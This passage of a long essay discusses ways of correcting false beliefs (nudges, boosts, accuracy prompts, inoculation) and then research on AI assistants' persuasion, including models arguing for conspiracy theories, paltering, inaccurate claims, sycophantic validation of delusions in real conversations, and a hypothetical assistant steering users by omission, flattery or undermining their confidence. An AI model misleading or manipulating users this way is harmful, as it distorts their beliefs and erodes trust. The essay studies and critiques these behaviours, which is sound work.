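In 1995 a British committee on drug safety announced that a new generation of contraceptive pills doubled the risk of thrombosis. Many women gave up the pill, and an estimated 13,000 additional abortions followed in England and Wales the next year. The announcement was true, but the risk had risen only from about one woman in 7,000 to two in 7,000. In *Boosting*, Herzog and Hertwig (2024) use the case to argue for giving risks as absolute numbers, which are less likely to push people towards a choice they wouldn't otherwise make.

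So when an explanation fails, the explanation itself may be at fault. Before deciding that Dana can't understand the evidence, her doctor could try a fact box, a one-page comparison of what happened to people who had the vaccine and people who didn't.

Researchers still disagree about how well corrections work, partly because experiments measure two different things. In a hypothetical experiment, people who have never seen a false claim are on average 20% confident in it, those who read it are 60% confident, and those who read it and then a correction are 35% confident. The correction has lowered confidence by 25 points (the correction effect), but confidence is still 15 points higher than if people had never seen the claim (the persistence effect). *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) defends a meta-analysis that combined both kinds of measure, against critics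 who hold that corrections work. Dana's doctor should look at the correction effect, because Dana has already heard the rumour and the doctor needs to know whether answering it will help.

### How boosts differ from nudges

If Dana is likely to meet more rumours like this one, her doctor might prefer to improve her skill at judging them. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) call this a boost. Unlike a nudge, which targets behaviour directly, a boost is meant to build a competence that people can choose whether to use. It needs their cooperation, so its purpose has to be transparent, and they can refuse to take part.

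Herzog and Hertwig give the example of a patient who walks into a clinic with a fever, chills and skin lesions. One in ten walk-in patients there has sepsis. These symptoms appear in 80% of patients who have it and 10% of those who don't. The chance that this patient has sepsis is 47%, although it is easy to assume that it is more than half. Someone with the right training would work this out by imagining 100 patients. Ten have sepsis, and eight of those have the symptoms. Of the 90 others, nine have the symptoms too, so 8 of the 17 patients with the symptoms have sepsis.

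Showing someone these numbers is a short-term boost, which helps her with one problem. Teaching her to convert percentages into numbers of imaginary patients is a long-term boost. In an experiment by Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer, people learned to do this from a computer tutorial in under two hours, and their performance hadn't dropped 15 weeks later.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest telling nudges from boosts in practice by withdrawing the intervention. It was probably a nudge if people return to their earlier behaviour, and more likely a boost if the change lasts. They admit that a nudge repeated often enough can leave a habit behind, and say it has then become a boost.

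This test needs adjusting for beliefs, because a belief can outlast whatever produced it. If Alicia took down her ugly photographs of John, Mia might still think him guilty years later without having learned anything about judging guilt. A better test is to ask Mia about a different defendant and see whether she weighs the evidence better than before. A good explanation may fail this version of the test too, since Dana might always remember what her doctor told her about one vaccine and be no better at judging the next.

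### Trials of accuracy prompts

An accuracy prompt is a nudge that reminds people to think about whether news is accurate, for instance by asking them to rate a single headline. It doesn't tell them which headlines to believe. For people who could spot a false headline if they stopped to think, it works much like an enabling nudge.

One research group pooled 20 of its own experiments from 2017 to 2020, with 26,863 participants, and found that accuracy prompts reduced people's intentions to share false headlines by 10% relative to a control group. Some researchers doubted that the prompts worked on American conservatives, so the two sides tested this together. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* reports their meta-analysis of 21 experiments with 27,828 people. In all 70 versions of the analysis, the prompts made Republicans and conservatives more discerning about what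 they shared. However, the effect of rating a single headline differed by party.

*Battling the coronavirus 'infodemic' among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria* describes an experiment on Facebook Messenger with smaller effects. Prompts reduced the sharing of misinformation by 4.9%, or 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 4.2). The warning flags and links to related articles that social media platforms use made no difference.

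Researchers also ran the prompts as advertisements in a randomised trial with about 33 million Facebook users. Among users who had shared misinformation the week before, the prompt reduced the chance of sharing any in the hour after seeing it by 2.6%. If 10% of these users would otherwise have shared some in that hour, the prompt stopped about one person in 385. A smaller trial on Twitter, in which users saw three prompts a day for more than a week, found an effect in the same direction.

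The early experiments asked what people intended to share, while the advertising trials recorded what they did share, so the drop from 10% to 2.6% doesn't measure one effect shrinking. Expecting 10% on a real platform would still be a mistake. A ministry might buy the advertisements anyway, since a small effect on millions of people can be worth a low price.

None of these results shows that prompts correct false beliefs, because people can stop sharing a rumour while still believing it. Dana already thinks she is being accurate about vaccines, so a reminder to be accurate probably wouldn't change her mind.

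### Inoculation and general suspicion

Psychological inoculation warns people about a misleading technique and shows them a weakened example of it, so that they will recognise it later. Short videos do this for emotional language, scapegoating and false dichotomies. According to Herzog and Hertwig, such videos helped people recognise manipulation and tell trustworthy from untrustworthy content, in controlled experiments and on YouTube.

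It is hard to tell whether people have become better judges or just more suspicious. Suppose a woman reads 100 true headlines and 100 false ones.

| | True headlines she believes | False headlines she believes | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| After training that sharpens her judgement | 80 | 15 | 35 |
| After training that only makes her more suspicious | 60 | 13 | 53 |

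The last kind of training would score best in a trial that counted only false headlines, although it leaves her making more mistakes than before. Signal detection theory, a method from research on perception, measures the ability to tell true from false separately from the readiness to call things false. In the last row, her ability is the same as before training.

In 2023, researchers used this method to reanalyse five studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, two games meant to inoculate players against misinformation. When the true and false headlines were comparable, the games didn't improve players' ability to tell them apart. Instead, players called more headlines false, including true ones.

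Larger analyses since then have reached different results. One covered 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious overall. Another pooled individual results from 30,530 people in 30 experiments and found that inoculation and training in media literacy made people more inclined to call news false but no better at judging whether it was. The analyses drew on different sets of experiments, and recognising an unreliable item isn't the same as recognising a false one, so the results may not directly contradict each other. Still, schools can't yet assume that inoculation will improve pupils' judgement.

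General suspicion is harmful because people already doubt too much true news. *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) summarises 67 papers with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of 303 comparisons. In 203 comparisons, they made more mistakes about true news than about false news.

The harm from greater suspicion also depends on how much of what people read is true. If 95 of every 100 headlines the woman in the table sees are true, becoming more suspicious makes her reject 19 more true headlines and believe about one fewer false one. Dana's mistake is to doubt something true, so a course that made her generally more suspicious could make it worse.

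Inoculation has also had a disappointing trial outside the laboratory. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behavior* describes two advertising campaigns that targeted 967,640 Twitter/X users with either an inoculation video about emotional manipulation or a control video. The inoculation video made no meaningful difference to what they posted or shared. The platform's loose matching of advertisements to users probably hid any effect, so the trial doesn't show that the video is useless. The researchers could also get significant effects in opposite directions depending on whether they looked at one hour, six hours or 24 hours, which is a warning about field studies in general.

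### Training people to check sources

Professional fact-checkers tend to leave an unfamiliar website quickly and search for what others say about it, a method its teachers call lateral reading. If Dana comes across a page by a "vaccine safety institute", she could find out who runs it in two minutes, whereas studying its arguments could take an hour.

Herzog and Hertwig consider lateral reading an effective boost. It also seems less likely than inoculation to encourage general suspicion, because a search can show that a source is reliable. Dana might find that the institute belongs to a respected university and trust it more.

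Simpler training gives people a list of tips for spotting false news. Andrew Guess and colleagues tested this in the United States and India in 2020 and found that it helped people tell mainstream news from false news. In June 2025, Pfänder and Altay still thought it unclear whether interventions against misinformation help people judge better or only make them more sceptical. Their new meta-analysis will separate these two effects, and it includes three of the experiments by Guess and colleagues, with between 3,273 and 4,907 participants each.

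It is also unclear how long the benefits last. Herzog and Hertwig acknowledge that very few studies of boosts have examined long-term effects and few have taken place outside the laboratory. One exception is a randomised trial in which patients taking opioids for chronic pain either used an interactive simulation of the drugs' benefits and harms or read a fact box. Nine months later, those who had used the simulation were more likely to have cut down or stopped. A boost can therefore have lasting effects, but understanding the risks of one's own medicine is a different skill from checking an unfamiliar website.

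### Whether nudges leave bad habits in place

In 2023 the philosopher Kengo Miyazono defended epistemic nudges with an example close to Dana's case. A health service can announce that 999 people in 1,000 have no severe side effects from a vaccine, or that one in 1,000 has some. In experiments with British and American supporters of vaccination, the positive wording led to a more favourable attitude. Miyazono concedes that beliefs influenced in this way are often irrational, but thinks the nudge is justifiable if it meets two conditions:

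1. The person is more likely to form a true belief with the nudge than without it.
2. She is no more likely to form an irrational belief with the nudge than without it.

Miyazono argues that a nudge can meet the second condition even if it exploits a bias, because statistics have to be worded somehow, so wording would probably have influenced the person anyway.

This is a good defence of a poster with room for only one sentence, but Dana's doctor can give both figures, saying that of 1,000 people who have the vaccine, one has a severe side effect and 999 don't. Miyazono doubts that neutral wording would stop people from being sensitive to wording, but the doctor would no longer be using that sensitivity to push Dana in one direction.

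The two conditions also compare a nudge only with doing nothing, so even Ben's ugly photographs could meet them if Dana's fear came from a frightening picture. Miyazono accepts that a nudge isn't justified when there is an obviously better option, so the doctor should first consider whether an explanation would work.

Daniella Meehan objects that nudges only mask vices such as dogmatism, as bubble wrap protects a vase without making it less fragile. She also thinks that over time they create a new vice, epistemic laziness, because people's reasoning weakens when they don't exercise it.

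Fratantonio agrees that curing a vice requires changing the person's dispositions. She describes Jenny, who believes whatever she reads, including fantasy novels. If Jenny's parents leave only history books in the house, she will form true beliefs from good evidence, and Fratantonio thinks Jenny may well know some history. But Jenny is still gullible, and the next fantasy novel she reads will convince her that unicorns exist. Fratantonio concludes that teaching people facts and making them better thinkers may require different kinds of teaching.

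Fratantonio is more hopeful about nudges than Meehan is. Whether their effects last is an empirical question, and she finds it odd to claim that nudges can't improve people's dispositions but can make people lazy. Both can be true, though, just as taking a lift doesn't train anyone's legs but never using the stairs may weaken them. Her better reply is that some nudges make people think. A picture of a fly in a urinal catches men's attention, and they aim more carefully. In a classroom, a nudge might get a student to ask herself why she believes something.

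Much depends on how often people meet nudges that do their thinking for them. One leaflet won't weaken Dana's reasoning, but a school that steered its pupils to every right answer might weaken theirs. (Riley's objection to nudge programmes also concerns their combined effect.)

### What boosts require

Boosts seem more respectful than nudges. *Ethics of boost* (2025) says that nudging "has a cynical ring to it", because it treats people as incorrigibly flawed. But a boost works only for people who are able and motivated to learn, and Herzog and Hertwig warn that this could increase inequality. If a ministry offered a free two-hour course on medical statistics, it would probably attract people who had a free evening and had enjoyed school. Nudges can also affect people unequally, because resisting them takes some knowledge and motivation.

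Offering training can also be a way to shift blame. Credit card companies have campaigned for lessons on personal finance in schools, and critics see this as an attempt to avoid regulation. Similarly, a platform that profits from false stories might offer its users a course in spotting them and then blame anyone who still believes one.

Training can also be one-sided. Suppose a ministry teaches people to recognise anti-vaccine campaigners' scare stories but doesn't mention that its own posters use the same technique. People gain a real skill, but the ministry has chosen which arguments they will learn to distrust, much as Ben chose which reports Dana would see.

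### Choosing a method

Explanation is usually best when someone is willing to listen and can follow the evidence in the time available. Dana's doctor could ask what frightened her, address it, and give her a page of absolute numbers to take home. Two hours of training in statistics would be a poor use of Dana's time if she only has to decide about one injection.

Nudging is easier to defend when the communicator has to choose some presentation anyway, when people share the goal, and when the nudge would still work if they knew about it. Herzog and Hertwig consider nudging questionable if people's goals are uncertain or conflict, if the nudge has to be hidden, if the people in charge may not be benevolent, or if the aim is lasting improvement across many situations. An accuracy prompt passes most of these tests, though it is meant to affect sharing more than belief. Ben's ugly photographs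 fail at least one, because they would hardly work if he explained why he chose them.

Training makes most sense when the same kind of problem will keep coming back and nobody will be there to help. A teacher is well placed to provide it because her pupils have to attend and have months to practise. She should test them on true claims as well as false ones, to check that they can tell the difference and haven't just become more doubtful of everything. She should test them again after the summer to see whether the skill has lasted.

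Some patients will hear a good explanation and still refuse the vaccine. If only the patient's health is at risk, the doctor can offer another appointment or suggest talking to someone the patient trusts more, and then accept the decision. During an epidemic, a ministry may have a stronger case for a nudge that bypasses people's reasoning, if it has already tried explaining and has evidence that the nudge works. It should still explain to the public what it did.

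## Measuring how AI assistants change beliefs

Dana's doctor had ten minutes, but an AI assistant can answer her questions for as long as she likes, and a ministry could offer one to everyone who doubts a vaccine. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper et al., 2026) lists persuasion and manipulation as one of three main ways AI could weaken people's capacity to form accurate beliefs. Experiments leave little doubt that assistants can change people's minds, but it is harder to tell from them whether an assistant has wronged anyone.

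### What an experiment has to measure

Suppose Dana's confidence that the vaccine is safe rises from 20% to 60% while she talks to an assistant. The assistant may have explained the trials, left out an awkward report, flattered her, or convinced her that she can't judge evidence. The size of the rise doesn't show which. Good evidence ought to have a large effect on someone who is badly mistaken, so a large effect isn't itself evidence of manipulation. Her ending up closer to the truth doesn't count against manipulation either, since that happens in all four cases.

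An experiment is more informative if it also measures some of the following:

1. How far beliefs moved compared with those of a control group, since some people change their answers anyway.
2. How accurate the assistant's claims were.
3. Whether people still changed their minds when the assistant gave them no evidence.
4. How much of the change remained weeks or months later.
5. Whether people afterwards judged new claims better on their own.

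The third measurement is a practical version of the proportionality test for nudges. The fifth helps show whether the assistant left people worse off as knowers, which is a separate question from whether it wronged them.

### Taking away the facts

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested whether evidence could change the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories. Many psychologists doubted it, because they thought believers wanted to believe. Participants described a theory they found convincing and explained why, and an AI model then generated counterarguments to those reasons. The conversations reduced belief by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in the two experiments, which is unusually large for a correction, and the effects persisted two months later.

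People might have changed their minds because of the evidence, because they deferred to a machine they thought neutral, or because they responded to its patience and warmth. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The 1,290 Americans in the first experiment were initially about 82% confident in their theories, on average.

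| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 10.9 |
| The model informs people and doesn't try to persuade them | 11.6 |
| The model keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| The researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| The researchers warn people that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The model tries to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

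Only the last version differed clearly from the ordinary conversation. The model's messages still stated that the person's theory was false, but they relied on stories, analogies and feelings. In 91% of conversations, the opening message included a prompt to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. This is close to route C, because the victims' suffering is not evidence of who planned the attacks. This version still moved about 6% of those who had believed their theory to the disbelieving side of the scale, compared with 16.5% for the ordinary conversation. If the theories held by that 6% were false, these people moved towards the truth with hardly any evidence.

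Rapport seems to have contributed much less than facts to changing beliefs. The model that only informed people was about as effective as the ordinary one, despite building far less rapport. The model without facts built as much rapport as the ordinary one but was much less effective. However, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more, so rapport may still have helped a little. Removing "the facts" meant removing several things at once, including sources, precise claims and reasoned argument.

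People warned that an AI is trying to persuade them have reason to expect a one-sided case, so Breakey's complaint about hidden selection has less force there. The warning made no detectable difference to the AI's persuasive effect, which suggests that the effect didn't depend on hiding the AI's purpose.

A second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, added a control group who talked to the AI about something else, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation about the belief and by 1.4 points in the control group. A single message tailored to the person's reasons lowered it by 11.8 points, so most of the effect didn't require a conversation.

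Another test is whether beliefs changed more than the evidence justified. In the ordinary conversation, belief fell from 80.5% to 65.9%, which roughly halves the odds. That would be the right response to evidence twice as likely if the theory were false as if it were true. The evidence against a faked moon landing is far stronger than that, so the average participant probably moved too little. The average change is therefore not large enough to suggest a nudge, although some individuals may have changed their minds because of something other than the evidence.

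### Arguing for a falsehood

These experiments show that people respond to what looks like evidence, whether or not it is true. Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against theories that people were unsure of. The version without safeguards raised belief by 13.7 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against one. OpenAI's standard version had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9.

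Participants liked the model better when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one. They rated its arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more. They did not think it was more biased. People's own impressions are therefore a poor guide to whether an assistant has misled them.

In a third experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. An automated fact-checker gave its claims about the same accuracy score whether it was arguing for or against a theory, 90 and 91 out of 100. The model still lowered belief by 11.2 points, but it now raised belief by only 4.8. It failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Sometimes it began by defending the theory and ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate facts.

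The remaining 4.8 points raise a different worry, that the model could still mislead people by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which psychologists call paltering. This is Ben's method on route B, used to support a false conclusion. A fact-checker who checked every claim in the conversation might find nothing to correct. To detect this, researchers would also have to decide what a fair account should include and check whether the assistant left it out.

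The damage was at least reversible. After the researchers told participants in the first experiment that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims, belief fell by 17.7 points, to below where it had started. But this correction came immediately and addressed the specific false claims the model had made, while someone misled by an assistant at home may never get a correction.

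### Persuading with many claims

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 people in Britain about 707 political issues. Most of these issues have no agreed right answer, so the study can show how far opinions moved and how accurate the models' claims were, but not whether people ended up closer to the truth.

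The researchers gave the models one of eight strategies. The most effective was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that draw on people's values and experiences, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Extra training helped more, at least with freely available models. For example, the researchers trained one model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would change someone's opinion most, and then used the reply it chose. This method added 2.3 points.

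The most persuasive models produced the most checkable claims per conversation and tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average conversation contained fewer than six, 16% of them inaccurate.

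The false claims may have been a by-product, since telling one model to make things up made it slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. If so, a developer who trains a model only to persuade could unintentionally end up with one that misleads people, even though the falsehoods don't help it persuade.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare. In typed conversations, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. After about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind.

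The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person, which reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People's suspicion that the persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

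It matters why more claims persuade. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing. Both would be ordinary responses to reasons. But people may also treat the number of arguments as a sign that a case is strong, which a persuader could exploit by adding padding. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't separate these explanations. An experiment could test the last explanation by giving one group five good arguments and another group the same five plus thirty true but irrelevant facts. If the second group's beliefs changed more, the extra change would be hard to defend as a response to evidence.

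This is in some tension with *Just the Facts*, in which shorter replies worked at least as well as long ones. But the shorter conversations in that study still contained about 18 claims, down from 26, which is a much smaller cut than from 37 to 12. A few good facts may also be enough to discredit a false theory, whereas policy questions have no such decisive facts.

In the 2026 study, AI also persuaded people to act. Participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, those who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more on average, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7p more. If this sort of influence wrongs people, the wrong may have little to do with their beliefs.

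### What lasts, and what people learn

In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

How long a belief lasts doesn't show what it is based on, since people can remember a conclusion long after they have forgotten the evidence for it. A follow-up that asked people for their reasons, as well as a rating from 0 to 100, would better show whether they could defend the belief the assistant had left them with.

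An assistant might also correct a belief without teaching people to judge the next claim. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people through three sessions over a month. In each session, participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with an assistant that tried to lead them to the right answer, and then judged new items alone. The assistant raised their accuracy on the items they discussed by about 21 percentage points. But on the new items, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

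This doesn't prove that the assistant damaged their judgement, because the study was small and had no comparison group that took the same tests without the assistant. Participants may also have been tired after the conversations, since their accuracy at the start of each session fell by less (6.8 points), and that fall could be due to chance. Still, they showed no sign of having acquired a skill, so the assistant failed the test for boosts, which is how well someone handles a new case.

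Rani and colleagues also looked at what the assistant did in each conversation. People it asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes before it helped them, and people it gave the answer to at the start tended to be worse. These are only correlations, and the assistant may have asked more questions of people who were already doing well.

### Looking for manipulative tactics

Researchers can also look for manipulation directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* used an AI judge to find manipulative cues in models' replies about public policy. The judge found them in 30.3% of replies when the researchers explicitly steered the model and in 8.8% when they did not. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common cues, but people who saw them were less likely to change their beliefs in the direction the model wanted. Maligning other people and making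 participants doubt their environment were associated with more belief change.

A conversation can contain a lot of manipulation and have little effect. That fits the view that manipulation may wrong people even when it fails, as a clumsy lie does. The correlations don't show that frightening people backfires, because a model might use fear more when someone is already resisting its persuasion.

Another approach is to expose the tactics and measure how much people's beliefs still change. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people talked with an AI that was trying to lead them to a negative belief. Those who had the ordinary conversation moved 15.3 points towards that belief, while those who saw notices pointing out manipulative tactics as they talked moved 3.3 points.

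This looks very different from *Just the Facts*, where warning people that the AI would try to persuade them did little. One explanation is that evidence still works on people who know someone is using it to persuade them, while a manipulative tactic works much less well once they recognise it. But the notices may only have made people more suspicious, as the inoculation games seem to have done. To rule this out, researchers would have to add similar notices to some honest conversations and see whether people also rejected good evidence.

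### Sycophancy

An assistant can distort someone's beliefs without trying to change her mind, just by agreeing with her. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) defines sycophancy in its experiments as actively affirming a user's views and reasoning, and compares a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that presents several perspectives. If the only comparison were with an AI that argued back, researchers couldn't tell whether agreement had raised people's confidence or argument had lowered it.

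Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how agreement could mislead even a perfectly rational person. In their game, players see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule behind them, which is that all three numbers are even. Suppose a player is undecided between that rule and a narrower one, that the numbers are even and go up by two. She mentions the narrower rule to an assistant, and it offers 8, 10, 12 as another example.

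If the assistant had picked its examples at random, they would be good evidence for the narrower rule. If only one in ten random sets of even numbers goes up by two, one such example should raise her odds on that rule from 1:1 to 10:1, and a second should raise them to 100:1, or 99%. But the assistant chose the examples to fit her guess, so it would have shown them whichever rule was right. The likelihood ratio is therefore one, and she should still be at 50%.

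Batista and Griffiths prove a more general result about users who treat such examples as random:

average probability of a rule after the example = probability of the rule before it

The average covers many users who start with the same evidence but guess differently. Each receives examples that fit her own guess and tends to become surer of it. The group gets no closer to the truth, because the examples only reflect what the users already thought.

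The experiment had 557 participants. When the examples were random sets of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule, and average confidence in their guesses fell by 56.8 points. When GPT-5.1 chose the examples without special instructions, only 5.9% found it, and confidence rose by 5.4 points. An AI told to confirm people's guesses produced much the same results as the unmodified model. The game is abstract and has no stakes, so the effects could be larger or smaller when people discuss politics or their health.

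The examples that GPT-5.1 chose could all be accurate and still mislead, like Ben's three reports. But Ben selects evidence to move Dana to his conclusion, while a sycophantic assistant selects it to support what she already believes. If she said that the vaccine was dangerous, the assistant might find her true stories of side effects. Even if she correctly said that it was safe, the assistant's evidence might make her far too confident.

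Sycophancy also affects how people see their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) studied people in conflict with someone else. A sycophantic AI raised their ratings of how right they were by 1.08 points and lowered their ratings of how likely they were to repair the relationship by 0.53 points. As with the model that promoted conspiracy theories, people preferred the assistant that served them worse. They trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again.

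### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

All these experiments placed people in conversations that researchers had designed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. The researchers used an AI classifier to analyze the conversations so that they didn't have to see users' messages.

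The researchers distinguished conversations that could distort someone's picture of reality from those that seemed to have done so. The classifier found a severe potential for distortion, which included confirming delusions and presenting fabricated information, in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). It found signs of actual distortion, such as a user adopting a conspiracy theory and acting on it, in 0.048% (about one in 2,100). The researchers also looked for actual distortion in moderate cases, so dividing the second figure by the first doesn't give the share of severe cases that led to it.

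These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, the first would mean 76,000 severe cases. Actual distortion is probably more common than measured, since the classifier could detect it only if the user revealed it in the same conversation. Most users whose beliefs had become distorted expressed no regret and continued to hold those beliefs.

The most common cause was sycophantic validation, and outright fabrication was rare. In a typical severe case, a user suspected that relatives or government agencies were spying on her. The assistant treated ordinary coincidences as confirmation, and she returned with a more elaborate suspicion, which it also confirmed. Users often already held the beliefs and asked the assistant to agree. Some accounts of manipulation require an aim to influence someone, and on those accounts this need not be manipulation. It is still a clear epistemic harm,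 and the user may have a complaint against whoever made an assistant that would agree with her.

The study can't show what these users would have believed without Claude. Someone who thinks her family is spying on her may find confirmation elsewhere, such as in search results or an online forum. An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning such people a sycophantic or a neutral assistant, but it would be hard to justify with people so vulnerable.

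Sharma and colleagues also analysed conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions received approving ratings more often than average. Companies have often trained assistants on ratings like these. If a user approves of an assistant because it confirmed her suspicions, training on her approval could make it more likely to confirm other users' suspicions.

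## Deciding whether an AI assistant may steer a user to the truth

Companies that train assistants on users' ratings may end up rewarding flattery. A company could instead reward its assistant for leaving users with true beliefs, by whatever method worked best. Suppose Dana asks such an assistant whether the vaccine is safe. The assistant correctly concludes that it is, and could take any of Ben's routes to convince her. On route B, it summarises three favourable reports and leaves out the fourth, because people like Dana tend to give it too much weight. On route C, it compliments her intelligence and makes the vaccine's opponents sound so unpleasant that she no longer wants to agree with them. On route D, it tells her that her messages show she is too anxious to weigh evidence.

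Philosophers dispute whether software can owe anybody anything, but either way Dana can direct her complaint at the people behind the assistant. Some people decided what to reward it for, and others may have written instructions for the particular product she is using. They can explain its methods, change them and apologise for them. If they rewarded it for changing minds and never checked how it did so, not having planned the compliments would be a poor excuse.

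### The case for steering

False beliefs can kill. A man who thinks a herbal tea will cure his cancer may put off an operation until it is too late. If only steering would change his mind, a developer who forbids it seems to care more about avoiding wrongdoing than about saving his life.

Some users also ignore evidence. Costello and colleagues got unusually good results with facts, yet most participants still believed their theories afterward. A defender of steering can say it takes nothing from these people, since argument has already failed with them. But the version without facts won over even fewer people, and facts might have persuaded those few anyway. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the facts first, then trying stories and emotional appeals on those who hadn't changed their minds.

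Sunstein's argument that nudges are inevitable can also be applied to belief. Order, length and tone frame every answer, so if the assistant is bound to influence Dana somehow, it might as well influence her towards the truth. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Philipp Koralus objects that Sunstein counts even a sunny day or a romantic moon as "choice architecture", which is like calling the uncharted Amazon rainforest garden architecture. He adds that large framing effects are hard to find and that some of them shrink with experience. For many questions, then, several fair wordings will leave people with much the same beliefs, and an assistant can use one of those.

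Even where no wording is neutral, the argument doesn't justify much. A doctor has to speak in some tone, but this doesn't entitle her to terrify Victor. Similarly, the assistant has to put the four reports in some order, but it doesn't have to leave one out.

### The case against steering

Dana expects a car advertisement to be one-sided, but she has no compelling reason to expect this of a general-purpose assistant that she came to for information. So her case meets Breakey's condition about expectations more easily than many human conversations do.

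She also can't see the method. Her screen shows the compliment, but not the missing report or the training that made compliments likely. Other people can't see it either. Anyone can photograph a ministry's misleading poster and complain, but an assistant may say something different to each user in private. Koralus thinks this makes it especially hard to hold anyone to account for personalised nudges. If everyone receives different ones, the public may share only a general notice that the AI "may contain nudges in the public interest", which he expects to be about as useful as a cookie banner.

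If a company announced that its assistant hides awkward evidence whenever it is sure of the answer, users would have to wonder whether each answer left something out, even when it didn't. If the company kept the policy secret, the policy would work only until someone found out.

The remaining objection is that a steered user can't catch the assistant's mistakes. Ben knows that the vaccine is safe because the example is set up that way, but a developer has to choose a policy for all the assistant's answers, some of which will be wrong.

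### How many errors users could catch

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims, of which 950 are true. It steers one group of users into believing every claim. Another group weighs the reasons for each claim and accepts 90% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. These figures are invented to illustrate the trade-off.

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Claims not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
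| Steered users | 950 | 50 | 0 |
| Users who weigh the reasons | 855 | 20 | 125 |

Weighing the reasons lets the second group avoid 30 errors but makes it miss 95 truths. A defender of steering will say that this is a bad trade, because the group misses more than three truths for each error it avoids. Missing a truth may also mean keeping a harmful false belief. When Dana rejects the claim that the vaccine is safe, she goes on believing that it is dangerous.

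An opponent can reply that errors differ in importance, since missing three facts about vitamins may matter much less than accepting one wrong dose. People who weigh the assistant's reasons can also say why they believe what they do, and they help to correct the assistant. If a million people use it, steering gives all of them the same 50 errors and gives nobody a reason to complain. If they weigh its reasons instead, about 600,000 people reject each false claim, and some can tell the developer why it is wrong.

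The trade-off also depends on the assistant's accuracy. If only 700 of the 1,000 claims are true, users who weigh the reasons miss 70 truths but avoid 180 errors. At these acceptance rates, and if a missed truth is as bad as an error, steering gives better results only if the assistant is right more than about 86% of the time.

Whether an assistant reaches that level depends partly on what it does when it doesn't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess, rather than decline to answer, on factual questions they can't answer correctly. In October and November 2026, the guessing rates for four leading models ranged from 4% to 59%.

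These rates leave out the questions a model gets right, so they aren't overall error rates. Suppose two assistants each know the answers to 700 questions out of 1,000. One guesses on 59% of the rest and gives 177 wrong answers, so about 80% of its answers are correct. The other guesses on 4% and gives 12 wrong answers, so about 98% are correct. Only the second passes the 86% mark. If the first steered people, it would use the same charm to promote its 177 wrong guesses as the answers it knew. This matters for Grundmann's theory too, because his nudger must normally know the truth about whatever she promotes.

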